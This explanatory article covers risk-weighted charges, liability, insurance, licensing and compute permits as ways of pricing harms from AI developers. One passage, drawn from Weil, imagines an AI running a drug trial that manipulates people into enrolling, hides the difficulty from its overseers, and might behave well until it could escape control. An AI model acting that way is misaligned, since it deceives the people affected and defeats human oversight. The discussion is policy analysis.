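# Exposure-weighted financial charges on AI developers

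## What an exposure-weighted charge is

An exposure-weighted charge makes the developer of an AI system pay, or keep in its own funds, an amount that rises with how much of the world the system can harm and how likely it is to cause that harm. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and makes it available, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies and people who use the model are its deployers. Related charges have long existed in other industries. Banking rules require a bank to fund risky loans with more of its owners' money than it uses for safe ones, and the United States government has charged nuclear operators a fee for indemnity against large accidents. For AI, almost all such charges are untried proposals.

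### External costs and the corrective tax

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview, a machine-written summary shown with Google's search results. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, summarises the complaint. The overview described a nonexistent lawsuit by the state attorney general against the company. Customers who saw the claim cancelled their contracts, and Wolf River puts its lost sales for 2024 at $25 million.

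If a court agrees, Google will have to pay Wolf River, which is seeking more than $110 million. Until then, Wolf River bears the loss, though it neither built the software nor chose to use it. Economists call such a loss an external cost, or negative externality: a cost that an activity imposes on uncompensated outsiders and that market prices leave out. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give examples closer to the fears about advanced models. When a new model makes cyberattacks cheaper, the victims and their insurers bear most of the cost. When a company pushes towards systems that might escape control, it keeps the gains while everyone shares the danger.

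The classic remedy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a tax could make whoever causes such costs take them into account. If each extra unit of an activity costs outsiders ten cents, a tax of ten cents a unit makes the producer internalise that cost, or bear it as if it were its own. The activity then goes ahead only where it is worth its full cost to society. According to Faivre and Cen, a taxed firm can do less of the activity, switch to a less harmful version of it, or pass the tax on to customers, who then buy less. Even a tax that customers end up paying can therefore reduce the harm.

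Two objections to corrective taxes matter for AI. The right tax equals the external cost, which is often hard to estimate. A tax also doesn't prohibit the conduct, so a firm may treat it as a fee and carry on as long as the conduct stays profitable. Faivre and Cen reply that a ban may be too strong a response to many harms, and that pricing those harms is then an advantage. This reply is persuasive for false search summaries but much less so for help with a biological weapon, which no government would want to allow at any price. A charge there could only work alongside a prohibition.

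Courts can also make a firm bear the cost of harm it causes, by awarding damages afterwards. A charge in advance adds the most where damages would fail to do this, above all where the developer is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it may cause.

### The basic formula

Most versions of the charge come down to one multiplication:

**charge = exposure × risk weight × rate**

Exposure is the amount of activity, property or people that the developer's systems could harm. Nobody can observe it directly, so a regulator has to choose a measurable quantity to stand for it, called the exposure base. This could be tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), revenue, users, or the computing power spent on training. The risk weight is a multiplier that raises or lowers the charge according to how dangerous each unit of exposure is. The rate is the amount of money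 charged per unit of risk-weighted exposure.

In this invented example, a developer has two products, a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that can move money between bank accounts. The regulator measures use in units of one million tokens. In one of every 10,000 units, the chatbot produces a falsehood that costs an outsider $1,000, so its average harm is ten cents a unit. In one of every 5,000 units, the agent sends $10,000 to the wrong account, so its average harm is $2 a unit. If the regulator gives the chatbot a weight of 1 and sets the rate at ten cents, the agent needs a weight of 20 for its charge to match its average harm.

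| Product | Exposure (units of a million tokens a year) | Risk weight | Rate | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50 million | 1 | $0.10 | $5 million |
| Agent | 5 million | 20 | $0.10 | $10 million |
| Agent, with human approval of large transfers | 5 million | 8 | $0.10 | $4 million |

The agent handles a tenth of the chatbot's traffic, but its developer pays twice the charge. The last row shows how the weight gives developers a financial reason to add safeguards. If the developer has a person approve large transfers, and the regulator accepts that this cuts the weight to 8, the charge falls by $6 million a year, so the safeguard is worth building if it costs less than that.

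Without the weight, the charge on the agent would be $500,000 whatever its developer did about wrong transfers, and the developer could lower it only by selling fewer tokens. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, finds this fault in the American nuclear fee. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running the plant more carefully.

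*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies much the same arithmetic to AI agents. It treats the expected harm from an agent as roughly the product of three terms: the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and a "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. The blast radius measures exposure, and the other two terms together serve as a risk weight. The paper borrows them from bank loan models, which use the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan that the bank then loses. It also warns of a crucial weakness in the analogy. Banks have long records of defaults, but harmful actions by agents are rare, and attackers work to make any past frequency misleading. A real regulator would therefore lack a figure like the "one in 5,000" in the invented example.

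### Expected loss and tail loss

The example used average losses, which don't distinguish steady, smaller harms from rare, very large ones. Much of the charge's design depends on that distinction. One developer's systems might cause $10 million of harm every year, while another's cause none in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining year. Both have an expected loss (probability times size, or the average over many years) of $10 million a year, so a corrective charge based on expected loss would bill them the same amount.

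The tail loss (the loss in a very bad year, such as one that comes once in a thousand years) is $10 million for the first developer and $10 billion for the second. Ten years of the second developer's charges would add up to $100 million, which would cover one per cent of the damage if the disaster came in the eleventh. A charge can be the right size to influence a developer's decisions and still be far too small to compensate victims.

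The same difference matters to insurers. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that carriers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. But they cannot price a fault in one widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once.

Data on AI losses are also scarcest in the tail. The incident reports that leading laboratories have disclosed show no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November note from the law firm Baker Botts. Any figure for a once-in-a-thousand-years AI loss therefore comes from theory or expert judgement, whereas small, frequent losses at least produce lawsuits and insurance claims.

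Some critics reject the whole approach because of the most extreme risks. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards, and that it could not repair a catastrophe that threatens humanity. This is plainly right about compensation, and Trout concedes that governments could not pay for such a disaster either. But a charge can also make a dangerous project more expensive before anyone starts it, and the objection does not rule out that use, provided that somebody can estimate the danger well enough to set the charge.

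### Capital, premiums, levies and fines

The formula yields an amount and leaves open who ends up with the money.

A capital requirement sets a minimum share of the developer's funding that must come from its owners rather than from lenders, so that the owners' money can absorb losses above the expected level. The developer keeps this money and may spend it, for example on data centres, rather than holding it as cash. The requirement costs the firm money because it limits how much the firm can rely on borrowing, which is cheaper.

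An insurance premium buys an insurer's promise to pay claims up to some limit. If no claim comes, the insurer keeps the premium. The price rewards safety only where the insurer has assessed the risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers seldom do this for AI agents. Most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary cyber and liability policies whose prices take no account of agents. In one survey the paper cites, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders' AI risk management was adequate. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only a hint that insurers are charging too little.

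A levy is a compulsory payment to a public body or a fund. The payer does not get the money back and receives no promise of insurance cover in return. The levy's effect on victims depends on the law that creates it. Faivre and Cen point out that the government can spend the revenue on something unrelated unless the statute reserves it for a purpose.

A fine differs from all of these because it follows a breach. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The violations are failures to publish, to report, to tell the truth about risk or to follow the developer's own safety framework. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would apply those amounts daily. A repeat violation could then cost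 $90 million in a month, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Under either version, a developer that files every document and follows its own framework owes no fine, however dangerous its model is, but it would still owe an exposure-weighted charge.

### Where things stood in late 2026

A search up to late November 2026, mainly of American and European sources, found no jurisdiction that charges AI developers according to risk. Two laws come close enough to be useful comparisons.

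The RAISE Act contains a small levy on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that each must pay a pro rata share of the running costs of the state's new oversight office. The subsection that creates the levy does not specify how to divide those costs. The total does not depend on risk either, because it equals the office's running costs.

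Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, very large services pay an annual supervisory fee in proportion to their average monthly users in the Union. The fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income, according to a European Parliament summary. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) accounts for the fees the Commission charged in 2025. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot to join this group, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold for the group is 45 million monthly users, and the declared figure for ChatGPT was 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under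 the DSA*.

This charge scales with exposure but has no risk weight, so two services with equal numbers of users start from the same fee even if one is far more dangerous. The net-income ceiling also weakens the link to exposure. The regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, takes net income to mean revenues minus costs, so a provider that makes no profit would seem to owe nothing, however many people use its service.

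The debate in Washington has focused on other tools. Senators were discussing a duty of care, government auditors and a role for the federal courts, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill relies on testing, incident reports and court orders. *United States*, Tam's overview of American rules for frontier AI, lists several similar bipartisan bills, none of them yet law.

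Some proposed charges include a weight for risk. Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program would collect a mandatory fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the chance of disaster. Under a risk-weighted token reserve, a developer would hold back a share of its token revenue, with a larger share for capable models whose behaviour nobody can verify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers write explicit cover for agents, reaching billions of dollars for large companies by 2030. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing such cover according to an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customer could lose.

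Better-known plans charge by size, so a careful developer would pay no less than a reckless one of the same size. The economists Korinek and Lockwood have proposed a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses as a way to discourage waste. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million, according to a hostile article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, wants a revenue-based levy on AI providers in Europe to pay for culture, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

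The European fee specifies only what to count. A government that wanted the whole formula would also have to decide how heavily to weight each unit and whose evidence to rely on. It would need a way to add up losses that may hit thousands of deployers on the same day, and it would have to decide whether the developer, an insurer, an industry fund or the state holds the money in the meantime.

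## When a charge gives developers reason to be careful

A developer that expects to pay for every harm it causes already has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. That reason weakens once the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people and firms behave when their assets are less than the damage they may do. Someone with $30,000 who risks a court judgment of $100,000 will treat it as a judgment for $30,000, since he cannot lose more than that. He will therefore take up some dangerous activities he would avoid if he had to bear the whole loss, and take too little care in them. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

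The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical AI developer that has $20 billion and whose model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Spending $300 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the precaution is worth its cost to society.

The developer can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution cuts its expected payment to victims from $200 million a year to $100 million. It would spend $300 million to save $100 million, so it declines. If the government instead collects a yearly charge equal to the expected harm, the precaution saves the developer $500 million, so the developer takes the precaution.

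| What the developer faces | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Saving | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Charge equal to expected harm | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Charge on exposure alone | $1 billion | $1 billion | None | No |

Liability alone would give this developer reason to take the precaution only if it had at least $60 billion. A developer that paid the full charge and also remained liable would pay twice for the first $20 billion of harm. The government could avoid this by charging only for the $80 billion that the developer couldn't pay, which comes to $800 million a year, or $400 million with the precaution.

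Even leading developers can be judgment-proof despite their high valuations. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. That valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a $100 billion disaster could wipe out much of that expected profit. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it under contracts it cannot cancel. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the suppliers holding those contracts could compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

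The legal rule also affects the incentive. Under strict liability a developer pays whenever its system causes the harm, while under negligence it pays only if it also failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives a poorly funded party the stronger incentive, because proper care removes the liability altogether. If courts treated the $300 million precaution as reasonable care, taking it would save the developer its whole $200 million of expected liability. This developer would still decline, but one with more than $30 billion would accept. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, another theoretical paper, reverses Shavell's ranking for care that costs money rather than effort, so the advantage of negligence is not settled.

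### Why the charge has to respond to precautions

The charge in the example worked because it halved when the danger halved. If the regulator cannot verify the precaution and bills by exposure alone, the developer can lower its bill only by deploying less.

A charge on exposure can still correct how much a developer does, at least where exposure tracks harm. Suppose one product accounts for half of the developer's exposure and half of its expected harm, so withdrawing it would cut the charge by $500 million. The developer will withdraw the product if it earns $400 million but keep selling it if it earns $600 million. Society gains from the withdrawal because the product was doing more harm than it was worth. But the charge gives the developer no reason to do the same amount more safely.

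Shavell found a more severe version of this problem in compulsory insurance. Full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and price accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured customer takes no care, which is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured customer would at least fear losing his own assets.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 in expected liability. If he has $500,000 of cover from an insurer who can observe his care, the same reduction lowers his premium by $500. If the insurer can't observe his care, being careful doesn't lower the premium, and having paid it, he has less money left to lose in an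 accident.

Shavell shows that in that last case, requiring people to own a minimum amount before they take part can work better than compulsory insurance. It keeps out those with the least to lose without making the rest less careful. But it also excludes some people who ought to take part. For example, a chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude operators who would gladly have paid the $100,000.

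A levy on exposure does less damage to incentives than badly priced insurance, because it leaves the developer liable. In the AI example, a developer that paid a flat levy would still save $100 million in expected damages by taking the precaution, while one with full insurance at a flat price would save nothing. These results come from theoretical models in which everyone knows the odds of an accident.

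### Punitive damages for near misses

A court could also correct the incentive after a smaller accident, without any charge in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. These damages would make the developer pay for having risked a catastrophe.

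In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part and does not report the difficulty to its overseers. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. The drug company can pay for those injuries, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people in ways nobody intended. A more capable system might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

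Weil would combine these damages with strict liability, because he thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Under negligence, a developer that ran all the standard tests would likewise tend to escape liability, even if its own engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. His framework also includes compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of his February talk (Harvard College, 2026).

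Suppose ten near misses occur for every catastrophe, so that the invented developer has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss each year. Punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would then cost it $1 billion a year on average, the same as the full charge, and it could pay each award. If the possible catastrophe were $10 trillion, each award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts this limit. He writes that punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks if there were only ten.

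Trout, who favours a compulsory fee on large training runs, has four objections to the proposal. Weil partly answers them in his writings, though not in reply to Trout.

Trout objects on legal grounds that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate constitutional due process and would require a shift across all of tort law. In a 2024 post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says wider punitive damages are feasible but will require action.

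Trout also doubts that courts could find enough smaller harms that correlate with the catastrophic ones. Weil concedes that liability will probably deter too little if the worst dangers give no such warning, and suggests a backstop for that case, like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. He also concedes, in the discussion of his post, that developers might learn to eliminate the warnings and leave the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. In the example, a developer that halved its near misses this way would save $500 million a year without reducing the danger. Weil's remedy is to base damages heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk, so that developers gain little by preventing harms unrelated to the catastrophe, but this would make the courts' task even harder.

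Trout thinks courts are poorly placed to estimate the size of the risk because their estimates would be improvised, vary widely from case to case and miss much of the available information. Weil agrees that courts would have to make such estimates, and he wants technical researchers to develop methods for doing so. Trout's fee also requires an estimate, which he would get by surveying experts, whereas a court would at least have an actual accident to examine.

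Finally, Trout thinks such damages would send developers such a faint and noisy signal that it might seem less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil argues for liability in general because developers know their systems better than any regulator and will use that knowledge if they must pay for the results. That does not answer Trout's point about lawyers. A fee has the advantage here because a developer can see in advance what it must change to pay less.

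### When the developer and the regulator disagree

So far we have assumed that both sides accept the 1 per cent figure. Suppose the developer instead believes the chance is one in 10,000. Even if it could pay the whole $100 billion, it would expect to pay only $10 million a year in damages, so it would not spend $300 million on the precaution.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, builds an economic model around this kind of disagreement. The model has one developer, two periods and *N* identical households. Each household that buys the AI system benefits from it, but each additional user slightly harms every household, including those that don't use the system. Nobody knows how large this harm is. In the first period, the developer may sell to a limited group as a beta test, and a larger test is more likely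 to reveal the harm. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

The economists assume that the developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. They judge outcomes by society's beliefs, so they treat the developer as wrong whenever it disagrees with society.

Let *b* be a user's benefit after subtracting any harm the system does to that user, and let *h* be the harm that one user causes to each household. The developer may also suffer from the harm, and χ is its share: 0 if it suffers nothing, 1 if it suffers as much as one household. Without regulation, the developer releases the system when

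***b* ≥ χ × (the developer's estimate of *h*)**

but release is good for society only when

***b* ≥ (*N* + χ) × (society's estimate of *h*)**

A tax can try to close this gap before or after the harm occurs. A tax after the harm charges the developer *N* × *h* per user for the harm that occurred. If the developer and society expect the same *h*, the developer's condition becomes identical to society's and it makes the right choices. But a developer that expects less harm than society does also expects a smaller tax, and one that is certain *h* is zero will release every time.

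A tax charged in advance uses the regulator's own estimate, so an optimistic developer cannot discount it. In the model, such a tax leads to the right final release decision. The regulator sets it at zero for a beneficial system and at the full revenue for a harmful one, which makes the developer withdraw.

An optimistic developer expects good results from a beta test and a profitable release afterwards, so it values the test too highly and includes too many people. The model's parameter α sets how quickly a larger test raises the chance of learning something. At a middling value of α = ½, a developer that expects twice as much future gain from the test as society does will test on up to four times as many people. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but if asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate for all developers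 is therefore a compromise that is exactly right for few of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low, the regulator permits full release at once. Otherwise, it permits a test on no more than a fixed number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The limit applies to every developer regardless of its beliefs, so the regulator does not need to know them. They compare this approach with Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before wider use. Anthropic restricted the release voluntarily, so the example shows that limited releases are practicable but is little evidence about compulsory ones.

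The model's case against charges is weaker than it first appears. In the model, a tax set in advance leads to the wrong outcome only in the size of the test. The paper's appendix describes a tax that matches the two-stage policy by taking all revenue unless the developer chooses the right number of users, though such a tax is effectively a limit on users. The developer in the model also cannot make its system safer. It can only choose how many people use the system and what they pay, so the result leaves open whether a risk-weighted charge would lead a developer to take the $300 million precaution.

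The model does not suit every danger either. In it, harm rises in step with the number of users, which is reasonable for fraud or false information. But a single user might be able to build a biological weapon, in which case a small test could be nearly as dangerous as full release. The model also requires that the regulator can withdraw a system. If release is irreversible, the testing stage has no purpose, and the best policy is to permit systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

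An appendix to the paper adds the judgment-proof problem by capping the tax at the developer's revenue. With this cap, a tax after the harm fails even when both sides agree about the risk. A tax in advance still leads to the right final decision, and the only error is again that the test is too large. This supports Shavell's argument for acting before the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that taxes after the harm perform well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce damages. They also mention a model by Gans, without hidden differences in belief, in which taxes in advance reach the best outcome.

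### Prices, quotas and tradable permits

The choice between a tax and a limit on users is part of an older debate about whether governments should set prices or quantities. Setting a price fixes the cost of each unit but leaves the total quantity uncertain, while a quantity limit does the reverse. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when firms know their own costs and the regulator does not. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, summarise his conclusion that a quantity limit is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large, unwanted change in quantity.

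Suppose developers plan 20 dangerous training runs in a year, each worth about $100 million to its developer. The regulator cannot tell whether each is worth $95 million or $110 million. If every run does $105 million of expected harm, a charge of $105 million works in both cases, because developers will go ahead only if the runs are worth more than the harm. Now suppose that inspectors can supervise only five runs, and that every run beyond those is far more dangerous. A limit of five would prevent the extra runs whatever they were worth, but a $105 million charge meant to stop most of the runs would let all 20 go ahead if each turned out to be worth $110 million.

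On this reasoning, a price suits harms that grow steadily with use, such as false search summaries, and a limit suits dangers that rise sharply beyond some point. But nobody knows where that point is for the most serious AI risks, so a regulator could also set the limit wrongly.

Tradable permits combine the two. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph bases his proposal on the European Union's carbon market. The Union capped emissions in 2005 but issued too many permits, and their price crashed. It later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by about 47 per cent. For AI, Christoph proposes a cap on the total computing power used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for each run and could trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a risk multiplier would raise or lower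 the number of permits the developer needs. With a multiplier of 2, a run of 10²⁶ operations would require permits for twice that amount. This is the basic formula for an exposure-weighted charge, except that trading sets the rate and total computing power is capped.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* would limit the computing power that companies use to serve consumers but leave training uncapped, because it holds that a cap on all development would be harsh and would damage research. This fits the paper's aim of reducing waste, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. The paper also distinguishes a cap from a credit programme, in which regulators set a baseline for each company. Under a credit programme the total can still grow with the industry, so a government worried about total danger would need a cap.

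Christoph concedes that computing power is not harm. The analogy with carbon is weak here, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, while one training run can be far more dangerous than another of the same size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. The charge would therefore have to rely mostly on the multiplier to reflect risk. Christoph also notes that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

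A permit market could also have too few traders. Only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do them once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In a market that small, a rich developer could buy up permits to shut out its rivals. Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing, citing carbon markets and bank capital rules. All his evidence comes from other industries because no such market exists for AI.

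### Harm that nobody can pay for

Weil observes that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction, and that even the deaths of a million people could bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance. A charge paid before any harm occurs can still influence a company's decisions.

To set the charge, however, somebody has to choose a probability and a value for the harm. Suppose a regulator values each life at $10 million, so a million deaths count as $10 trillion. If it puts the yearly chance of that many deaths at one in 1,000, the charge is $10 billion a year. At one in 100,000, it is $100 million. The first charge might put a developer out of business, and the second would be a minor expense for a large one.

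Experts disagree by at least that much. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have dismissed such fears as overblown. Averaging these opinions in a survey would not show which is right.

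Putting a price on extinction is harder still. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion, not counting the generations that would never be born. Even if the chance of extinction were one in a million a year, the annual charge would be $80 billion. A charge that exceeds everything a developer could earn from the system has the same effect as a ban, as the tax on a harmful system does in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues. A regulator that believes the danger is that great might as well prohibit the system openly.

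### The case for licences and bans

Some critics would begin by requiring permission rather than setting a charge. The opinion piece in Common Dreams proposes that Congress require a federal licence before a frontier developer can sell shares to the public. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment and let the authorities halt training, regardless of the developer's contracts for computing power. The article notes that the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 only under federal licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a similar system in which only developers that accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. Governments could encourage developers to join by making access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part.

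A regulator can stop a developer rich enough to pay a charge and continue by refusing it a license. Licensing also doesn't require an exact price for a catastrophe, but the regulator still has to judge which systems are too dangerous, and that judgment depends on probabilities that people disagree about.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disputes van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's view that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In a Noema essay, he argues that nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe, so no regulator can write rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. Common Dreams claims that licensing made the nuclear industry safer without destroying it, but Weil thinks that legal caps on liability, together with strict regulation, have almost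 entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States. Both may be partly right, since rules can make an industry safer and also much smaller.

Weil's argument is stronger against detailed safety rules than against a regulator's power to refuse approval. A regulator that does not know how to make a system safe can still decline to approve it until the developer produces convincing evidence that it is safe. This would also delay useful systems that were safe all along.

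Licences and charges can also work together. Shavell pointed out that safety rules do not make a firm pay for the danger that remains after it complies, so it may still do too much of the activity. If a regulator licensed the invented developer on condition that it took the $300 million precaution, $500 million of expected harm a year would remain. A charge for that amount would lead the developer to consider whether the system was worth running at all. The licence proposed in Common Dreams would also require a payment of this sort, in the form of insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms.

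It would go further and make executives personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care. Shavell had considered criminal penalties for the same reason, since a person with too few assets to be deterred by financial liability may still fear prison. He added that such penalties are costly for society to impose.

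## How exposure can be measured

Insurers choose an exposure base for every kind of policy they sell, and actuaries have written down tests for a good one.

### What insurers count

An insurer multiplies its exposure base by a price to get the premium. For private cars, the usual unit is the car year, or one car insured for twelve months. McClenahan (2001), in *Ratemaking*, gives an example in which 814 claims arise from 32,458 car years, or about 25 claims per 1,000 car years. Multiplying that frequency by the average cost of a claim gives the expected loss per car year. An insurer can therefore check its base against incoming claims, but a regulator of AI would have few claims and would have to choose a base largely by reasoning.

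Werner and Modlin's textbook for actuaries sets three criteria for an exposure base. It should be directly proportional to expected loss, so that doubling the units doubles the expected loss. It should be objective and inexpensive to verify, which also makes it hard to manipulate. Finally, insurers should hesitate to replace a base they already use, because a change can make individual premiums jump and past data hard to compare.

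Because of the first test, insurers use the house year as the base, rather than the house's value, and adjust the price for value separately. A $200,000 house has a higher expected loss than a $100,000 house, but not necessarily twice as high.

Insurers use payroll to measure exposure to workplace injuries. Payroll and the risk of injury both rise when a firm hires more people or its staff work longer hours, whereas a count of employees would miss the longer hours. But payroll also depends on wages, and in the 1980s critics argued that unionised firms with higher wages paid too much for medical cover. They wanted insurers to count hours instead. Insurers kept payroll, partly because they feared the transition, and adjusted other parts of the price. AI has no established measure of exposure yet, so a regulator could choose freely, but its first choice might be just as hard to change.

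Mileage tracks accidents more closely than car-years do, but drivers who estimate their own mileage have a reason to understate it. Devices in the vehicle can now record the distance, and some insurers of long-haul lorries have switched to miles. An exposure base that is too easy to manipulate can become usable once a device can measure it.

Manufacturers' exposure to liability for defective products is harder to measure. The best base would be the number of products in use, but most manufacturers cannot track it, so insurers use gross sales. Werner and Modlin note that sales are a better proxy for use with a cup of coffee, which somebody drinks at once, than with a lawnmower, which may run for many years.

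### Training compute and tokens

Training compute is comparatively easy to verify. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether they use it to train models or to run finished ones.

Training compute is a poor guide to expected loss. Training happens before anyone uses the model, so a model with a billion users can have the same training compute as one that its developer shelved. The link between compute and danger also weakens as training methods improve. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations, its charge halves even though the danger does not. Trout would correct for this with "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor that a government agency estimates. In this example,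 a factor of 2 would restore the original charge. The charge would then depend partly on the agency's judgement instead of only on a measured quantity.

Token counts rise with use, and developers already bill customers by the token, but tokens are not a standard unit. Each developer's software splits text differently, so the same sentence can produce different counts on different models, and translating it can change the count again. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different model families and languages. They are less worried about developers splitting text into fewer tokens, because this saves energy. Under a charge for harm, however, it would be a loophole, because a developer whose agent sent the same mistaken payments using half as many tokens would pay half as much.

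Token counts are also hard to audit, because only the developer can see how its model produced an answer. A developer could report a smaller but technically valid count for the same text, claim to have used a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens its model generates while working out an answer.

Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit. The cloud company that runs the model first tries to verify the count from outside. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, the developer must open its systems to an auditor. They concede that the first two stages are still unsolved research problems, so a tax introduced now would need the third, which is the most intrusive. They would apply the same duties to a developer that owns its data centres, but that company would then be checking its own count.

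The proposed tax is meant to protect public finances and living standards, so it covers sales to final consumers and exempts a chatbot that one business sells to another. If a charge for harm copied that exemption, it would leave out, for example, the agent that a bank uses to make payments.

### Revenue and users

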